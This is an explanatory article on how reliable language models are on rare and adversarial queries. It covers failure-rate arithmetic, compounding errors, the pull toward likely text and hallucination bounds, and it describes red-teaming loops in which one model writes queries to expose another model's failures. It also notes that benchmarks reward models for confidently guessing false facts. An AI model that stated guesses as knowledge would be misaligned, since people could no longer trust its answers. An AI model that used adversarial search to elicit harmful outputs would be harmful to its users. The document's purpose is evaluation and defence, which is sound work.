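# Reliability of language models on rare and adversarial queries

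## What reliability on rare and adversarial queries means

The reliability of a language model is the probability that it does the job its users need, without failure, over some stated future use. Models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini now answer most ordinary questions correctly, and many of their remaining failures involve rare or adversarial queries. Rare queries are ones that seldom come up in use or were scarce in the model's training text. Adversarial queries are ones that a person or a search program chooses because they make the model fail. A query here means everything the model receives before it answers, including earlier turns of a conversation. A failure may be a wrong answer, such as a miscounted total, or unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison, and the same statistics apply to both.

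The definition of reliability comes from software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies it to language models and distinguishes it from safety and security, because a model that makes frequent harmless errors is unreliable but not dangerous. Zhao also argues that reliability depends on the users and their conditions of use as well as the model, so two people can have quite different experiences of the same highly ranked model.

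### How a model produces an answer

Most language models in use today are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", that word joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end. Models can answer questions this way because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

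A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. In the toy example, Jurafsky and Martin show the probability of "all" rising from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the top token wins every time. At ordinary temperatures any token can come up, including ones to which the model gives a tiny probability. There are a great many of those, and together they carry enough probability to produce odd sentences fairly often. This is why developers usually lower the temperature or cut off the tail of unlikely tokens.

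Language models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which one large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the researchers kept the order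 constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly.

This kind of randomness affects failures as well as wording. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small open model, given the same safety prompts many times, failed on about 7.6% of answers at temperature 1 and still on about 5.4% at temperature zero. With only a few samples per prompt, the estimated failure probability was close to zero.

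### Which query arrives, and which answer comes out

A failure rate is meaningful only for a specified query distribution and failure criterion. The distribution describes a population of queries and how often each one occurs, and the criterion determines which answers count as failures. The failure rate is the share of queries from that distribution on which the model fails. The same model has a different failure rate if the population changes from homework questions to tax questions, or if the criterion becomes stricter.

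Chance enters twice. One draw decides which query arrives, and another decides which answer the model gives to it. To separate the two, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probability: the probability that one fixed query x produces a stated failure when the software samples the answer at random. Write it p(x), and write D(x) for how often x occurs. The failure rate is the average

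failure rate = Σₓ D(x) · p(x)

Models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose model A fails every time on one query in a thousand and never on the rest, while model B fails one time in a thousand on every query. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%, and a test that takes one answer per query cannot tell them apart. The difference matters to a user who gets a failure, because asking again nearly always works with model B and never works with model A.

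Real models mix the two patterns, and the first can be severe. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) covers 34 models answering clinical questions from memory. High-risk errors averaged 12.0% per question but were concentrated in a small group of questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, 33 of them with a high-risk answer, so asking a second model would not have helped on that question.

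### Measures of risk over many queries

Someone who runs a model for many users cares about what happens over a whole batch of queries. Jones and colleagues define three quantities for n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ.

The *worst-query risk* is the largest of those probabilities. It describes the most effective single query in the batch, and Jones and colleagues define it in order to forecast it for deployments much larger than any test. The *behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, say 50%, so it counts only queries that produce the failure routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. Query i passes with probability 1 − pᵢ, and since the software samples each answer separately, the probability that all of them pass is the product of these terms.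 Hence

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

If each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1%, but the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead 999 of the queries never fail and one fails 63% of the time, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-query risk is 63%. A developer could deal with the second case by fixing the model's behavior on one query, whereas the risk in the first case is spread evenly across all 1,000. Jones and colleagues found cases like the first in their experiments, where the aggregate risk was high although no single query had a high chance of producing the harmful output.

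If the queries are independent draws from a distribution with failure rate f, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the complement, the probability of no failures in the next n tasks. By this measure, models A and B above are equally reliable. Their chances of failure differ once someone repeats a query or picks one on purpose.

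### The arithmetic of scale

Small differences in reliability mean large differences in the number of failures. Over a million queries, a model that is 99.9% reliable fails about 1,000 times, while one that is 99.999% reliable fails about 10 times.

| Reliability per query | Expected failures in a million queries | Chance that a 1,000-query test shows no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
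| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 99% |

A person asking ten questions a day would meet a failure about every 100 days with the 99.9% model and about every 27 years with the 99.999% model. That person might never notice which model they had, but the company serving it would notice quickly. According to Jones and colleagues, test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, even 99.999% reliability means 10,000 daily failures.

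As the last column of the table shows, a perfect score on 1,000 queries is likely for any model that is at least 99.99% reliable, and quite possible for one at 99.9%. Testers therefore need far larger samples or better sampling methods to show that a failure rate is very low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates that one small open model fails on 0.0254% of variations of a grade-school mathematics problem, and another on 0.0614%. An ordinary benchmark would score both at about 100%, but over a million such problems they would fail about 254 and 614 times.

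### Rare failures and failures nobody can find

A model may be called reliable because it fails on fewer than one in 100,000 queries from a given distribution, or because nobody can find a query on which it fails. These claims require different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

Reliability on rare queries is an average over a distribution of queries. A tester can draw queries at random from that distribution, grade the answers, and put an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. The limit holds only for that distribution, so the tester has to repeat the test if users begin asking for other things.

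The claim that nobody can find a failing query covers every possible query, including strings that no ordinary user would type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different queries of 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because a query that makes up a trillionth of the traffic adds at most a trillionth to the failure rate. A model can therefore be 99.9999% reliable and still have a query on which it always fails. An attacker who knows that query can send it however rare it is in ordinary traffic. If the attacker sends only that query, the failure rate on the attacker's traffic is the query's elicitation probability.

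Evidence about this claim has to come from search, in which people or programs try hard to find a failure. Finding one refutes the claim. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than it looks because, as Jones and colleagues point out, an optimiser may explore the wrong kind of input or get stuck before it reaches the best attack. They also note the opposite error, in which a search finds a failure too rare ever to occur in practice. Whether such a failure matters depends on who will be using the model. A one-in-a-trillion failure can probably wait if nobody is trying to break the model, but not if people are.

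Taken literally, the claim that no query fails is almost certainly false for any model that samples its answers from the full range of tokens, because nearly every query then has some tiny chance of a bad answer. A testable claim needs a probability threshold and a limit on the attacker's effort, for instance that a skilled attacker given a week will find no query with an elicitation probability above 1%. Even if this claim is true, an attacker who finds a query at 1% and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

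### How consistent current models are on easy questions

The best recent measurement of how models do on simple tasks is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models in late 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote seed questions and kept those that at least one of five then-current models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then made variants of each seed by changing names, order or layout without changing the task. The final set has 136 families of four questions. A family stayed in only if at least three out of four people solved its seed without tools.

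Each model answered each question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of correct answers. The stricter score, pass^4, is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. A model that gets five out of six right has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question but a pass^4 of only one third, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer. Family pass^4 multiplies this score across the four questions of a family, which gives the probability that all 16 picked answers are correct.

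| Model | Single-try accuracy | Same question right four times | Whole family right, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Both sources of chance affect these numbers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across all answers, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far less consistent. It solves 83.6% of questions at least once in four tries, but only 52.6% on all four. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on whole families, averaged over the 18 models, to questions that a model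 missed all six times, and the other half to questions that it got right on only some tries.

Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models often fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions drew 11 wrong answers out of 324, so a tester who tried only those would have seen few failures.

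Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. Images accompany 58% of the questions, which explains only part of that share. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had been changed.

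Models should make fewer errors in everyday use than these scores suggest, because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions that models had failed. The questions weren't tailored to most of the models tested, though, since 16 of the 18 came out after collection ended. Single human raters answered 90.8% of the final seed questions correctly, and a reviewer attributed every miss to a slip by the rater. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on the vision tasks and worst on the mathematical ones, while models showed the opposite pattern.

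## Why next-token training leaves models weak on rare queries

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with example answers, ratings and rewards to make it useful. There are three well-known arguments that failures originate in pretraining. The first is that small errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. The second is that models favor common text even when the right answer is uncommon. The third is a theorem about facts that rarely appear in the training text. Each argument suggests a different place to test for failures, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

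### Errors that compound over a long answer

The compounding-error argument comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), LeCun supposes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this gives 37% for n = 1,000 and 0.7% for n = 5,000. For a 1,000-token answer to be right 99% of the time, e would have to be about one in 100,000. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated this argument in September 2025.

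The formula implies that a 1,000-token answer is right 90% of the time if the per-token error rate e is 0.0001, but only 0.004% of the time if e is 0.01. A model that gets 99% of tokens right on unusual material could therefore fail on almost every answer of that length there, while doing well on ordinary requests.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the three assumptions it needs: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and errors are never corrected.

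The chance that all n tokens of an answer are right is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eₜ is the chance that token t is wrong given that every earlier token was right. This formula holds whether or not the errors are independent. If eₜ stays above some fixed level as the answer goes on, the product decays exponentially. But if eₜ shrinks fast enough, because the opening of an answer determines most of what follows, a long answer can be nearly as likely to be right as a short one.

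The formula is also inaccurate when e varies between queries. Suppose e is 0.002 on half of all queries and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but 57% of 1,000-token answers are correct instead of 37%, and all the wrong answers are to queries in the first half.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that tokens are not equally risky. Grammar and the preceding text settle most of them, while a few key tokens, such as a date or the word "not", decide whether the answer is right. With k key tokens out of n, their formula is

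P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest.

Concentrating errors on a few key tokens makes long answers more reliable only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer's length, n. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average, and all the errors fall on 50 key tokens. Each key token then has an error rate of 2%, and the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, about the same as LeCun's formula gives. If an answer ten times as long has only twice as many key tokens, it is fully correct 13% of the time, against less than 0.01% under LeCun's formula. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k does grow slowly, and perhaps stops growing, but they have not measured it. This seems plausible for an essay on one subject, but less so for a long calculation, where every line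 can introduce a new error.

Models can also correct themselves. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula does not allow. Miranda proposes comparing that formula with one that includes recovery, in which an answer goes off track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), which is 91% when e = 0.001 and r = 0.01. Miranda has not yet reported which formula fits real systems better.

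Correcting an earlier error helps when only the final answer matters, as in a mathematics problem. It does not help when the failure criterion forbids something from ever appearing, such as instructions for making a poison, or when the model has already sent a command that deletes a database. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses long answers with a measure of success under which later tokens never undo an earlier error, so its results best fit cases where a later correction does not help.

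Another participant in the LessWrong discussion defends a weaker version of LeCun's claim, arguing that small differences between a model's token probabilities and those of human text multiply over a long answer. Eventually the answer is unlike anything in the training text, and the model has no examples of how to continue. Someone else replied that text can be unlike the training data and still make sense, which seems right. Testers can still use the defender's prediction that models will recover worst from mistakes in the kinds of thinking that people don't do in public. The internet is full of grammatical slips followed by correct text, so models can learn to recover from those, but it has far fewer records of a scientist making a mistake and working back out of it.

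### Measurements on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how errors compound in a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But the best model in this experiment, the open Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the first-turn rate.

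Part of the rise came from the growing length of the text. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model did worse when the record contained more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too got worse as errors were added. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and another mistake fits a run of mistakes.

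An older result on arithmetic fits this. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of a product better when they are given the correct earlier digits than when they generate the whole number. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so the earlier digits should not help.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how the error rate grows when earlier errors make later ones more likely. If q is the error rate with no earlier errors, and c is the amount by which each earlier error raises later rates, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.01, the rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 5.3% at step 400. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit c to data.

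Sometimes a single error persists. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model, also without reasoning, keep a ledger for 400 steps, with a counter that went up by one at each step. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one of the model's earlier lines so that the counter was 10 too high, the model went on counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When Serval added a reminder of the true value before every message, the model corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs.

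The ledger task also required the model to recognize records it had seen before, and its error rate on this rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in all 20 runs but had little or no measurable effect on the model's addition. So one value of e cannot describe even this small task.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer, do much better. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of likely ones. This training may explain the result, but the models' working never mentioned their earlier answers, so they may have ignored them.

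The same researchers then gave models many words to add up in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

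Models from late 2026 still do worse on longer tasks when the work is hard. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra on its own and Fable 5.1 in the coding agent Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had the smallest drop. A coding agent may help because it lets the model run its code and fix errors, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

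It is harder to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, plots their success rates against the time people need for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits these data well. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under it, an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute. Ord now thinks instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

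Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind cannot show whether the risk of failure changes within a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half have a 10% chance. The average starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is 1.5%, although the risk has not changed within any task.

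Nguyen and Fithian (2026), cited by Zhao, found that when METR ran one agent repeatedly on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Failure therefore depends heavily on the task. Zhao also asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps and compared their accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. The longer lists in the query seem to be the largest cause of this drop. A long task can therefore be harder from the first step, before errors can compound.

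### A pull toward likely text

Length explains only part of the trouble with rare text. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured how far GPT-2, an early model, was off in estimating the probability of sentences, and compared this with the error that would result from compounding token-level errors. On longer sentences, which also tend to be rarer, the actual error was larger than compounding would produce.

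McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models trained to produce likely text would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on mechanical tasks where likelihood has no bearing on the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for an ordinary sentence as for a jumble of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable word sequences and 13% when they were improbable ones.

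| GPT-4's task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of the task is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a cipher | Probability of the text in the query | 21% | 11% |

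A model's accuracy depends on how common the task is, as well as how common the text is. Ciphers with a shift of 13 are over 100 times as common on the internet as those with a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same message into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. These failures are easy to miss because the wrong answers read well, so a tester has to check them against the correct ones.

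Bayes' rule shows why the probability of the answer matters more than that of the query. For a query x, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, and P(x | y) reflects how well it fits the query. P(x) is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose a model's estimate of P(x | y) is 1,000 times higher for the right decoding of the cipher than for a wrong one. If the two are equally likely as text, the right one is 1,000 times more probable. But if the wrong one is ordinary English and 10,000 times likelier as text, it is 10 times more probable than the right one. If the model applied the cipher perfectly, it would give the wrong decoding zero probability, so a high P(y) can favour a wrong answer only where the model is unsure of the task.

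Unusual queries can still reduce accuracy somewhat, because the model has been trained on less text like them. The last row of the table shows this kind of effect. Accuracy is low in both columns, perhaps because an encoded message is an improbable string of letters whatever the original message was.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. This was a large improvement over GPT-4, but it was greater for probable messages than for improbable ones. GPT-4 failed on improbable messages less than twice as often as on probable ones (87% against 49%), while o1 failed on them more than six times as often (53% against 8%).

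o1 nearly closed the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of some tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when forming them from the second letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, and the gap reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. Testers may therefore be able to use the number of reasoning tokens to detect a weakness even when the score is near-perfect.

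The evidence for later reasoning models is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model it tested made many errors on names when decrypting two types of cipher. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding words, so these errors fit a pull toward common text, but the paper does not compare likely and unlikely answers to the same task. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) asked six models, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whether they knew the shift cipher. Four gave examples with a shift of 3, which may mean that this shift dominates their training text. A few errors in *Humanity's First Exam* also fit this pull, because the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given.

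On mechanical tasks, a model can avoid the problem by writing and running a program, which decodes likely and unlikely messages equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest this remedy.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Unlike a cipher, a stranger's birthday follows no rule that a model could learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text must state false facts at a certain rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to queries and may answer "I don't know". It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

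The proof rests on a link between writing answers and judging them. Take a collection of queries with answers, half of them valid ones from the training text and half wrong ones chosen at random. Now use the model's own probabilities to sort them, counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any query has. If this sorts many answers wrongly, the model must also produce many wrong answers when it writes. The exact statement is

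error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any query. For birthdays, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny.

The term δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces answers from the group above the 1/E threshold and how often such answers occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model produced these answers too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and further training would normally make that change.

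For facts with no pattern, the bound depends on something that one could count. Let s be the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples, the theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Facts seen once matter because we can use them to estimate how many facts the training text has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we pick one training example at random, the chance that no other example covers the same fact is s, by definition. So s is a good estimate of the chance that the next query is about a fact the model has never seen. On those queries the model can only guess or abstain, and a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365.

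Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the singleton rate s is 20%, 2/E is 0.5% and the term with N is 1.5%. A base model with δ near zero must therefore give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example. At the same singleton rate, the lower bound on errors falls below 8% with a million statements, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum.

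The theorem assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the training examples, that all the training text is true, and that each fact has only one wording. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher as a result. The theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern, and when they do follow one, the error rate should be lower. For example, a model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, so it should do better on nationalities than the bound for birthdays suggests.

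*Innovation* (2026) separates the original result's claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the hallucination rate is close to the share of facts missing from the training text. One version of the bound no longer implies a minimum hallucination rate once the training set is large enough, but a larger training set helps with rare facts only to the extent that it contains them.

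The proof applies to any system that learns to match the distribution of its training text, even one that doesn't produce text one token at a time. A new architecture with the same objective would therefore have the same limit.

A model can avoid the lower bound on errors by abstaining. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It abstains far more often than the training text does, which makes its δ large and removes the bound. Post-training can move a model in this direction, which is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

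Retrieval avoids the bound in a different way, by using software to find relevant documents and add them to the query, so the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. The theorem assumes that the right answer can't be predicted from the query, which is no longer true once the query contains the fact. If the search finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain. Search also doesn't help with errors of skill. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and found the one D.

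### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most tests reward guessing over abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model that can answer 70 of 100 questions, and would guess right on one in ten of the others, scores 70 if it abstains on those 30 and 73 if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on right-or-wrong tests are therefore training them to guess.

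Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the query itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c in its answer then expects to score

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model that always guesses now scores 73 − 27 × 3 = −8, while the one that abstains still scores 70. Stating the threshold matters because a model cannot otherwise know how much risk the tester wants it to take.

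Repeating a query about an obscure fact can also expose a guess, even when the tester does not know the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A consistent answer is much weaker evidence that the model knows the fact, since a model may repeat the same error every time.

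### Which predictions have held

| Argument | Where failures should be most common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Long answers on any subject | Longer tasks do fail more often, but not at a constant rate per step, and models can recover from errors |
| Pull toward likely text | Improbable answers and rare versions of familiar tasks | Clear in GPT-4 and o1, indirect for later models |
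| Hallucination bound | Arbitrary facts that the training text seldom or never mentions | Proved for calibrated base models; abstaining and retrieval avoid it |

LeCun's conclusion that autoregressive models are doomed has held up worst. His formula is a reasonable first estimate where every step matters and nothing checks the result, but a model that makes one error in 10,000 steps can do a lot of useful work. The claim about likely text led to the most specific prediction in advance, and that prediction came true in two generations of models. The claim also explains why a model can have an excellent average score and still get certain kinds of answer wrong half the time. The hallucination bound is the best supported, but it is the least informative about finished products, whose error rates depend on how often they abstain or search.

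A short test should probably start with obscure facts, with search switched off, because failures there are easy to provoke and check. It should then cover familiar tasks with an unfamiliar detail that makes the right answer look less normal than a tempting wrong one. Long tasks cost more to run, but some are worth including, especially with an error already in the record. In all these cases the failures should cluster on a few input values, and an adversarial search can find more of them by targeting those values directly.

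None of the three arguments would have led a tester to the misread pictures behind most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

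## Using models to write the test queries

Finding weak spots that no theory predicts takes many varied queries, and people write them slowly. A language model can write one for about ten cents or less, so testers now often use a model to write queries that test another model or itself.

The practice goes back to 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. Later that year, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* used models to write 154 sets of test questions about behaviours such as agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. In both projects, the researchers chose in advance what kind of failure to look for.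 Most newer methods leave part of that choice to the model that writes the queries, so it needs the results of earlier queries as input.

### The generation loop

The newer methods differ in detail, but they follow roughly the same loop:

1. **Collect seeds.** These can be queries that the model under test has already failed, questions from an existing benchmark, or just a list of topics.
2. **Generate queries.** A language model, here called the author, reads the seeds and writes new queries, usually with correct answers.
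3. **Run the model under test** on the new queries.
4. **Mark the answers.** A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which answers are failures.
5. **Summarize the failures.** A model groups the failed queries and describes what they have in common.
6. **Generate more.** The author gets the new failures, or the description of them, and the loop returns to step 2.

In step 6, the author learns which queries worked, which turns the loop into a search. Each round then starts from the model's earlier failures, so the model should fail on more of the new queries than if the author wrote freely. But the author may keep writing the same query with small changes. A tester therefore has to decide how closely the results should guide the author, which model should be the author, and how to keep the queries varied.

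### Finding patterns in a model's own errors

*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Challenge, a version of the loop in which GPT-4 both wrote the test queries and was tested on them. The researchers collected 189 queries that GPT-4 had failed, some from the internet and some from earlier studies. They showed GPT-4 the queries, its answers and the correct answers, and asked it to describe the patterns behind its errors. It produced 14 patterns.

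For each pattern, GPT-4 wrote ten new queries in each of four subject areas and then tried to answer them. People commented on whether each query had made the model fail, and GPT-4 used the comments to make the description of the pattern more precise. Eight patterns remained after two rounds, once the researchers had dropped any pattern for which GPT-4 could handle more than half of the queries.

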